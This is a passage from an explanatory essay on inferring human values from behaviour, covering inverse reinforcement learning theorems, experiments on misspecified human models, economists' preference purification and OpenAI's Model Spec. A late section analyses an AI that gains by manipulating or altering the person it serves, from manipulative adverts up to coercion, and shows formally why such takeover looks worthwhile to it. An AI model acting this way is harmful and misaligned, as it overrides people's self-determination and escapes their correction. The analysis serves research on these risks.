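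They scored each method by how much true reward an agent would collect if it planned perfectly for the inferred reward function. Averaged over all demonstrators, a program that assumed perfect rationality got 67 per cent of the maximum, and one that assumed noisy rationality got 80 per cent. A program that learned the planner from known rewards got nearly 90 per cent, and one that learned it by starting from a near-optimal planner got about 86 per cent.

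The learned planners lost some performance, however, because the network planned only approximately. For a perfectly rational demonstrator, an exact planner got 98 per cent and the learned ones about 87 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the gain from adapting to biases, and recommended a compromise between learning biases and specifying them.

They also ran versions without the near-optimal start, which come close to an experimental test of the theorem. The average score fell to about 3 per cent in one version and below zero in another. Yet the version that scored 3 per cent predicted behaviour better. It correctly predicted 72 per cent of the perfectly rational demonstrator's moves in new mazes, compared with about 63 per cent for the versions with the near-optimal start. Its reward score was also identical for all twelve kinds of demonstrator, which suggests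 that the planner accounted for the behaviour without the reward function, as in the indifferent pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann had seen an early version of this work and called it a promising first try. It fits their proposal to add a few assumptions and let data do the rest. But the added assumptions still determine what counts as a mistake:

| Assumption | What it treats as normal | What it treats as error | Verdict on the dessert |
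|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Everything | Nothing | The person wants to lock it away and to eat it |
| Noisy rationality | The most frequent choice | Random slips | Dessert and health are worth the same |
| Present bias | Choices made in advance | Giving in to what is near | Health |
| Misjudged enjoyment | Choices made on the spot | Bad forecasts | Dessert |
| Planner learned from known rewards | Whatever fits the rewards supplied | Departures from those rewards | Depends on the training tasks |
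| Planner kept close to optimal | As much behaviour as possible | Whatever remains | Depends on how the researchers measure closeness |

Keeping the planner close to optimal resembles Jackman's principle of Charity and the rule of choosing the function that makes a speaker wrong least often. That rule gives no reason to prefer either reading of the dessert, since the person makes one mistake a day under both.

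### What a wrong model costs

Skalse thinks that no behavioural model will ever be completely accurate, because a full account of how preferences lead to actions would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. The practical question is whether a nearly correct planner gives a nearly correct reward function.

In Shah and colleagues' mazes, wrongly assuming perfect rationality did much more harm with some demonstrators than with others. The program that made this assumption scored 87 per cent with perfectly rational demonstrators and 83 per cent with short-sighted ones, but less than 9 per cent with noisily rational ones. The researchers suspected that the short-sighted demonstrators, despite their bias, revealed the location of the best square when they ended up there.

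In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof requires the unlikely coincidence that the person's behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the observer records.

They then found a condition that rules out such cases. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further must never make them switch back. Let θ* stand for the numbers that describe the true reward function and θ̃ for the inferred ones, and let π* be the person's real policy and π̃ the policy that the model predicts for the true reward function. Then

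E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[D_KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

The left side is the expected squared error in the reward. On the right, D_KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the constant c depends on how strongly the condition holds. Under this condition, improving the model of the person lowers the limit on the error in the reward.

Hong and colleagues tested this on ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The program had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. Its errors were larger when it assumed a nearly optimal pilot, and they shrank steadily as the researchers made its model of the pilot more like the real players.

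Skalse and Abate reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. In 2022 they proved that a program must have exactly the right discount rate to be sure of finding a reward function with the right best policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that, contrary to what they had supposed, a nearly right rate does not guarantee a nearly right result, however small the error in the rate.

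The reason is that some changes to a reward function affect behaviour at one discount rate but not at another. Suppose an observer thinks a person discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, when the true factor is 0.8. Take any reward function and add a bonus of 90 for entering the kitchen, a penalty of 10 for each step of staying there, and a penalty of 100 for leaving. If the person leaves on the next step, the penalty of 100 is discounted to 90 at the observer's rate and cancels the bonus. At that rate, the additions don't change behaviour, so the observer can't rule them out.

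At the true rate, however, the charge is worth only 80, so each short visit to the kitchen gains 10. A helper that used this reward function with the correct rate might send the person in and out of the kitchen all day. If the rates differed by only 0.001, a bonus and charges a hundred times as large would have the same effect.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. If a program assumes even a slightly wrong discount rate, it can't guarantee that the reward function it infers will be less than 0.5 from the true one. They describe this distance as nearly orthogonal, meaning that the two reward functions are almost unrelated. (By their formula, 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and a right angle to about 0.71.) The same holds if the program is slightly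 wrong about how actions change the world, but getting β wrong does no harm.

They also prove that tiny errors in observing behaviour can matter. Suppose that a noisily rational person slightly prefers one of two options, so that the difference in reward multiplied by β is 0.001. The person will choose the preferred option about 50.02 per cent of the time. An observer whose estimate of that frequency was off by a twentieth of a percentage point could get the preference backwards.

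These are worst cases, and a program that favoured simple reward functions would be unlikely to add huge bonuses for visiting the kitchen. Skalse and Abate left open whether a similar theorem holds for people with the kind of present bias in the $100 and $110 example.

The two sets of results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify one reward function, which Skalse and Abate say is rarely true. Hong and colleagues also measure error by the ordinary distance between reward functions, which can be tiny even when one function is the negative of the other. They acknowledge both limitations. In Lunar Lander, the unknown reward is a single number, the position of the pad, and none of its possible values represents wanting to crash. The good results therefore depend on an assumption about what players want as well as on the model of how they fly. Skalse and Abate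 accept that narrowing the range of reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, if the true one stays within that range.

### Beliefs, attention and theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others think and want. Bayesian models of it narrow the range of planners by assuming that people act sensibly on their beliefs, even if those beliefs are false. An observer then infers beliefs and desires together, starting from a prior probability for each combination.

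For example, an observer who knows the woman's watch runs fast and assumes she goes by it can conclude that she wants a pill every six hours.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) uses the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If the observer already has evidence that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake becomes more likely. But if that evidence comes from Ben's earlier behaviour, the observer needed a planner to interpret that behaviour too.

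De Font-Reaulx is mainly concerned with things people never have a chance to choose. Hardly anyone has demonstrated that they don't want a scorpion in their bedroom, but we can safely assume it even of a stranger, because we know that people value their health. De Font-Reaulx proposes that machines should make the same kind of inference from one value to another. The value of an outcome o is its value in itself, r(o), plus the difference it makes to other things the person values:

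V(o) = r(o) + Σ_i Impact(o, x_i)

Suppose having flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and she believes a vaccine would cut her risk from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. Her expected loss is 10 without the vaccine and 4 with it, so the vaccine is worth 6 to her even if she gets nothing else from it.

This approach addresses the counterpart of Kripke's finitude objection more than the error objection. It extends known values to new cases by assuming that people act rationally on their values and rationally derive some values from others. It also relies on a kind of normal conditions, since de Font-Reaulx defines a person's valuation of something as how they would judge it if they encountered it. In the dessert example, this definition removes both the discount for delay and the bad forecast. But it favors health if Reading A is true and dessert if Reading B is true, so it doesn't help an observer choose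 between the readings.

De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do about values that rest on false beliefs. If someone values smoking only because they think it is harmless, the machine could help them smoke, or it could act on what they would want if they knew the truth. The machine can use a model of the person's beliefs to identify the error, but the model does not determine which option the machine should choose.

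Other recent methods make similar assumptions about particular kinds of error:

- *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) infers goals from how people act on their beliefs about where objects are, so looking in the wrong place counts as a false belief and not as a strange desire.
- *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) has a language model propose what an agent might prefer and judge which actions each preference would make likely. The tests involve agents heading for restaurants, some of which are closed. An ideal Bayesian reasoner provides a comparison, and it too needs a rule for how preferences lead to actions.
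- *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) assumes that people plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings because their attention is limited. It states openly that researchers need stronger assumptions about behaviour when data are scarce or when predictions have to carry over to new situations.
- *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) infers how a person with limited mental resources plans, and looks for the environments that would reveal most about this.

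Some researchers have applied the same approach to RLHF. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites work by Gong and Zhang, who use a person's stated preferences to infer both a reward function and the person's possibly false beliefs about how the world works.

All of these methods could misinterpret the dessert example. A program that looked only for false beliefs would favour Reading B, because a bad forecast is a false belief and present bias isn't. A program that looked only for limited attention might infer that the person forgets about their health once the dessert is in front of them, and so classify eating it as the mistake.

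### Tests in which the experimenter knows the answer

Shah and colleagues could score their methods because they had written the demonstrators' reward functions. Hong and colleagues knew where the landing pad was and assumed that the players were trying to land on it. Such tests show that a method works when its assumptions hold, and sometimes how badly it fails when they don't. They can't show that the assumptions hold for someone whose preferences nobody has stipulated, so success in them doesn't solve the problem the theorem raises.

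One could object that scientists test instruments this way. They calibrate a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water, where they already know the temperature, and then trust it elsewhere. Researchers could likewise calibrate a bias model on cases where nobody seriously doubts what people want. Almost everyone who plays Lunar Lander is trying to land, and almost nobody wants flu. This is a reasonable way to build a useful system, and it is consistent with the theorem because the clear cases supply information that behaviour alone doesn't.

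The difficulty is getting from the clear cases to the disputed ones. Shah and colleagues assume that people plan the same way across tasks, but they admit that this assumption is very strong, since people probably have different biases for different tasks. For example, someone who misjudges gravity in a game may still judge desserts well.

The choice of clear cases can also decide the result. Suppose one team trains a program on people who have joined a diet programme, and treats keeping to the diet as the known reward. The program will learn that people give in to food when it is near, as in Reading A. Another team trains a program on diners who rate their meals, and treats the ratings as the known reward. If the diners often enjoyed dessert more than they expected, the program will learn that people underestimate future pleasures, as in Reading B. Each program could score perfectly on new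 people from its own group, and the two would still give different answers about whether to unlock the cupboard.

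## Who chooses the idealization when an AI infers values

If two equally accurate programs disagree about what a person wants, someone has to decide which one to use. This suggests an argument that an AI does not discover what a person values but serves an idealized version of that person, which somebody else has chosen:

1. A person's behaviour fits many idealized versions of that person, each with different errors removed.
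2. A list of normal human biases selects one of these versions, because it determines which of the person's actions are errors.
3. Nothing in the person's behaviour selects the list.
4. Therefore, whoever sets the list chooses which version of the person the AI serves.

Take the person who works in the morning and rests in the evening. If giving in to tiredness is on the list, the idealized version of this person works all day; otherwise, it may be no different from the actual person. An AI that served the first version would get the person to work in the evening, while an AI that served the second would let them rest.

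Theorem 1 guarantees that many versions of a person's values fit their behavior, but most of them are absurd, and some differ only in scale. Assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the versions with the sign flipped, in which people want the opposite of what they pursue. Sometimes the same action is best under all the remaining versions. The woman with the watch may want a pill every five hours or every six, but she doesn't want the whole bottle at once under any sensible version.

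A list of biases also rarely singles out one idealization. If the list includes tiredness, an observer still has to decide how much of an evening's rest is a mistake. Adding biases usually leaves more idealizations to choose from, because each bias is another way to explain an action as an error. A designer who leaves the list empty is still making a choice, since that amounts to assuming perfect rationality.

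The theorem shows that behaviour doesn't determine the list, but other evidence may bear on it, including how the person's brain works and how things feel to them. If there is a fact about what the person wants, whoever sets the list is guessing at it and can be wrong. If there is no such fact, as on Armstrong's view that preferences are a matter of interpretation, they are making a decision. Either way, the list affects what the AI does. A doctor who settles on a diagnosis chooses the treatment but not the illness. Similarly, the argument shows that someone chooses which version of a person the AI serves, but not that anyone chooses what the person values.

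### The economists' inner rational agent

Economists have had a similar dispute. Traditional economics assumes that people have stable preferences that don't depend on context, and judges policies by how well they satisfy those preferences. Behavioural research has cast doubt on this assumption. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) use the term "preference purification" for a common response, in which economists treat departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that this approach implicitly models each person as an inner rational agent trapped inside an outer psychological shell.

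In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the inner agent follows the best policy for R, and the shell is whatever makes the planner fall short of it. But a planner and a reward function are only mathematical functions, so using them doesn't commit anyone to believing there is a rational agent inside the person. The criticism applies when someone uses R as a reason to interfere. If a person's true self wanted to work all evening, getting them off the sofa would be a kind of rescue. If there is no true self, the AI needs some other reason to prefer the idealized version's choices to the actual person's.

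*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which is roughly about reasoning well, from structural rationality, which is roughly about having attitudes that fit together. On the structural account, economists who purify someone's preferences are not looking for a hidden reasoner. This avoids the implausible psychology, but requiring attitudes to fit together may not be enough to select a single set of preferences. Someone who resolves every morning to work in the evening, and every evening decides to rest, could become consistent by working or by giving up the resolution.

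*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents an impossibility result about purification and argues that economists' approaches differ mainly in the axiom they use to infer what is good for people from what they choose. Some assume that what is good for a person doesn't depend on context. Others assume consumer sovereignty, roughly the principle that people's own choices have authority. For example, a person might choose work over rest in the morning and rest over work in the evening. An economist who made the first assumption and treated the time of day as context would say that one of those choices was a mistake. An economist who made the second could accept both, so the two could give different advice even if they agreed on all the data.

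The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends reconstructed preferences but does not fully endorse the approach that Infante and colleagues attack. They acknowledge this in their reply to him, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016).

### The designer

A company that builds an AI makes many of these assumptions before anyone uses it. OpenAI has written down some of its own in the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced a new version on 29 October 2026, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI treats instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value.

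This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Giving an instruction is itself behaviour, and OpenAI has decided that it should usually count for more than other behaviour. Suppose someone tells an AI that they want to work in the evenings, and then rests every evening. On OpenAI's assumption, they probably want to work, whereas an economist who inferred preferences from choices would conclude that they want to rest.

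OpenAI also tells its models what to do when people might regret their instructions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model may suggest that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

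One example in the Spec resembles the case of the locked dessert. A user asks the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model should ask a simple question and place the order if the user confirms the exception. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, it should order them without asking. thezvi would prefer to let users set rules that take considerable effort to undo.

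OpenAI's rule doesn't mention any bias, but it suits some users better than others. A user giving in to temptation can confirm the order in a second, so the rule protects them very little. A user who has changed their mind gets the cake with hardly any trouble. The stronger lock that thezvi wants would leave the first user better off and the second worse off. A designer who decides how hard it should be to undo an instruction therefore favours one account of users' mistakes over another.

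The designer's choice need not be arbitrary, however, because good reasons can exclude many rules even if they don't leave exactly one. A government that sets a speed limit of 50 can't prove that 48 would be wrong, but it has good reasons to reject 5 and 500. Similarly, a designer has good reasons to give instructions a lot of weight. People can see what they asked for and complain if they don't get it, whereas they would struggle to correct a model that acted on a secret theory of their desires.

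The designer doesn't have complete control either. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Model Spec, sets boundaries and trains its models to follow them. Developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

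A model also has to interpret the Spec itself. In the passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI asks models to interpret its instructions, including those in the Spec, the same way they interpret a user's. A model therefore needs some assumptions about what people mean before it can apply the written ones. Still, outsiders can criticise a written assumption, as thezvi does, much more easily than one that exists only in a company's choice of training data.

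### The person and the regress

The person whose values are being inferred seems to have the best claim to choose the idealization. An AI could show them a list of biases and ask which ones they regard as their own mistakes. The person who rests in the evening might answer that tiredness keeps them from doing what they want.

An AI can ask a person what they want, but their answer is more behaviour to interpret. They may have described what they want, or tried to sound hard-working. To tell the difference, the AI needs assumptions about the mistakes people make when they describe themselves. It could ask the person to approve those assumptions too, but it would need further assumptions to interpret that approval, and so on.

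Spizzirri (2026) describes a similar regress in *The Specification Trap*. When someone's values conflict, an AI might look for their preferences about how to resolve the conflict. Spizzirri objects that those preferences are themselves values and can also conflict. The regress must either end in an arbitrary choice or go on forever.

People are also partly unaware of their own biases, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, and the order of the questions can affect their answers. For example, someone might agree to let an AI interrupt their evenings if it had just asked whether they wanted to get more done, but refuse if it had just asked whether they were getting enough rest. Whoever wrote the questions would then have helped make the choice.

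The regress is vicious if the AI needs proof that it has the right list, because each answer supports the list only given a further assumption. More answers wouldn't help, since they are all part of the person's policy, and by Theorem 1 the whole policy fits any reward function.

In ordinary life, people stop asking long before they have proof, and they have reasons for doing so. If a friend says "Wake me at six" and then adds "Yes, even if I complain", hardly anyone would ask again. They assume that someone who has thought about a question and repeats the answer probably means it. Nobody can derive this assumption from behaviour alone, but it is much weaker than assuming a whole list of biases. Spizzirri's two options leave out stopping for a good reason that falls short of proof. An AI can also stop when further answers wouldn't change what it does.

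A person who has never considered whether their evening rest is a lapse may have no settled view for the AI to discover, and may decide as they answer. The AI would still have to check that they understood the question and that nobody had pressured them, but it wouldn't have to find an earlier preference behind the answer. A person can therefore have authority over the list without being able to prove that it is correct, though that authority means little if the AI can steer their answers.

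### The human community

People often agree about what others want and when they are making mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded from this agreement that people must share normative assumptions. Perhaps the AI should use those assumptions.

This idea also suggests a reply to the original argument. When a friend corrects the woman's fast watch, we don't say the friend is choosing her values, and an AI that corrected it on the same assumptions wouldn't be choosing them either. But the AI's interpretation may not face the same checks as the friend's. She can tell the friend to leave her watch alone, and she has other friends who may see her differently. An AI used by millions of people could make the same mistake about all of them at once.

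People's shared assumptions also vary more than everyday agreement suggests. The 1984 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. Its author attributed this to different cultural conceptions of the person, not to differences in thinking, experience or information. If so, giving both groups more facts about the people they were judging might not have made them agree. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite research that found cultural differences in basic intuitions about rationality.

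People within one culture disagree too, as in the experiments on the Allais paradox. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a judgement of someone's rationality can reflect the judge's personality and how others presented the issue to the judge.

Despite these findings, people do agree about some behavior. Nearly everyone assumes that a person who walks into a glass door hadn't seen it. People probably agree less about whether someone who rests in the evening is lazy, sensible or worn out, and an AI would most need help with cases like this.

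OpenAI has tried to consult the public more directly, on the principle that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. They largely agreed with its Model Spec, and OpenAI made changes based on the disagreements.

Each participant ranked four possible responses to a prompt without reading the Spec, and OpenAI had a model rank the same responses according to it. The company acknowledges that the Spec leaves a lot open, so the results depend partly on which model interprets it. The survey therefore compared the participants' preferences with one model's reading of the Spec. The participants only gave their views, and OpenAI decided what to change.

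### The AI and what it learns from human text

An AI might instead learn people's shared assumptions from their writing. Novels, diaries and complaints to advice columns are full of judgements about who gave in, who forgot and who had a change of heart. A system that predicts such text well must also predict these judgements well, so it may have learned the assumptions behind them without anyone listing biases. Researchers were already relying on something like this in 2025, when they had a language model suggest what an agent might prefer.

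The evidence that models inherit these assumptions is mostly indirect. The AI company Anthropic proposes on its Alignment Science Blog that later stages of training refine a language model's idea of a particular character, the Assistant, and that users mainly interact with this character. If that is right, the Assistant may interpret users much as people in the training text interpret one another.

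Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* suggests, more tentatively, that values common in the training text may be easier to teach, because a model might only have to learn to point to something it already represents in detail. Both ideas are about how a model acquires its own character and values, not whether it judges people's mistakes as people do.

A more direct hint comes from OpenAI's survey, in which the company told its ranking model simply to apply the Spec. OpenAI notes, however, that the model's earlier training included data related to human preferences, which probably influenced its rankings. This suggests that a model can bring assumptions from its training to a task that doesn't call for them. OpenAI raised this as a possible flaw and did not measure how closely the model's assumptions matched people's.

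Even if a model learned everything in human writing, someone would still have to choose the idealization. Human writing includes the view that an evening on the sofa is a waste and the view that it is the point of working. A model that learned from both would learn that people disagree. Later training might make it favour one view, and the company decides what that training consists of.

Predicting a judgement is also different from accepting it. A historian can learn what an astrologer would have said about someone born in March without believing it. Similarly, a model could learn that most people would call the evening's rest a lapse, and this would still leave open whether it was one. To act on people's judgements, the model needs the further assumption that they are roughly right, and more text of the same kind would only add more judgements to predict.

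### When an AI gains by taking control

The choice of idealization has the most serious consequences when an AI can change the person it is supposed to help. Armstrong and Mindermann give a mild example in an appendix, in which a system shows people manipulative adverts and infers from their purchases that they really like the products. More extreme methods would include propaganda, drugs and coercive brain surgery.

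To model this, Armstrong and Mindermann add a switch to the person's world. While it is off, the person follows their usual policy π. If the AI turns it on, the person follows the best policy for a reward function Rᵃ that the AI has chosen. They then consider a person who is rational while the switch is off and wants what R describes. Three accounts fit what this person does:

- The person is rational throughout, and when the switch is on they want what Rᵃ describes.
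- The AI has overridden the person's rationality, but by coincidence the person still does what they now want.
- The person wants what R describes throughout, and the AI has forced them to act against it.

Only the last account treats the AI's interference as a loss to the person, and the person's behaviour gives the AI no reason to prefer that account. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an AI overrides a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their policy leads to high regret. This definition applies only once someone has chosen a compatible pair. It also has no natural default, so an AI that could make a person perfectly rational and doesn't is overriding them too.

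Suppose that the AI is certain that R is the right reward function. If it leaves the person alone, the person collects V^π_R. If it turns them into someone who pursues R perfectly, they collect V*_R. The AI's gain from taking control is

V*_R − V^π_R = Reg(π, R)

which is exactly the person's regret. The more someone's mistakes cost them, according to the AI, the more it gains by taking over. For the person who works in the morning and rests in the evening, this gain is 0 if they want exactly what they do. If they want to work all day but get tired, it is 1. An AI that accepted the first account would have no reason to interfere, whereas one that accepted the second would gain by making the person incapable of resting.

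Even a perfectly rational person isn't safe. Suppose that the AI thinks there is a small probability, ε, that the person would really want whatever it made them want. Altering them is then worth

ε V*_Rᵃ + (1 − ε) V^πᵃ_R

where πᵃ is the policy they would follow afterwards. The AI can choose an Rᵃ that is very easy to satisfy. Imagine a rational person whose best possible day is worth 1.2, when the highest conceivable value is 2. The AI could change them so that they wanted exactly the day they already had, which would then be worth 2. If ε is 0.01, the change is worth 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 1.2 = 1.208. This is slightly better than leaving them alone, so the AI would make the change. The person would go on behaving just as before but would no longer want anything better.

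Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model doesn't yet capture ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination. One remedy would be to lower the rewards for anything that happens after the AI has altered the person. If the tired person would give up 1.5 to avoid being altered, a gain of 1 doesn't justify altering them. But the AI would have to infer that number as well, and with a suitable list of biases it could attribute even a fierce refusal to bias.

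A developer can also forbid the AI to take control, whatever it thinks the person wants. Clubic describes an example from the Spec in which a model books a business trip to London within agreed limits, including a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. The model must not exceed these limits even if doing so would serve the user's interests. Thezvi reports that the Spec also requires models to support human oversight, correction and shutdown. Rules like these protect people whom the AI has misunderstood, but they also mean it must sometimes hold back when it has understood them correctly.

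### Acting when several readings remain

Suppose an AI has narrowed the working-day example to two readings. Either the person wants exactly the day they have, or they want to work all day but get tired. On both readings, they want to work in the morning. An AI that acted only where the readings agreed could therefore prevent interruptions in the morning but would do nothing about the evening.

This policy is cautious, but it depends on someone having already excluded most readings. If every reward function were still possible, no action would be best under all of them, and the AI could never do anything. Doing nothing isn't neutral either, since it leaves the person resting, as one of the two readings recommends. Comparing regrets doesn't help, because leaving the person to rest when they wanted to work has a regret of 1, and so does making them work when they wanted to rest. Tossing a coin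 every evening would reduce the expected regret to ½ on either reading, but few people would want a helper that decided this way whether to make them work.

Spizzirri argues that a system can't put off such choices indefinitely. When values conflict, a designer can have the system keep every option that isn't worse than another on all counts. But the system can carry out only one of these options, so it must weigh the values against each other, break the tie arbitrarily or defer to a human. The same is true of conflicting readings of a person, but not of the morning in the example, where the readings don't conflict.

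Asking works best when the person can easily answer. In another example from the Spec, which thezvi quotes, a user asks for chicken pad Thai from any nearby restaurant. An old order confirmation mentions that the user has a severe peanut allergy. The model should ask whether to add a note about the allergy before placing the order. Understanding the reply doesn't require a theory of human irrationality. thezvi thinks the example is odd, since pad Thai normally comes with peanuts, but agrees with the general point.

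Questions take up people's time, though, and Spizzirri objects that deferring to a human on every decision doesn't scale. Answers are also less reliable when the person has no settled view, because the wording of the question may help produce the answer. An AI that asked the tired person every evening whether they really wanted to rest would be pressuring them as well as gathering evidence.

The remaining option is for the AI to pick a reading and say which one it picked. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives an example from the Spec in which a model helps someone compare job offers. The model may use priorities the person has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows these assumptions and lets the person correct them. If the person sees that predictable hours put one job at the top, they can reply that those hours mattered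 only while their children were small, and the model can easily rank the offers again. Showing the assumptions is much less useful if the model has already accepted a job for them, or if they never read the explanation.
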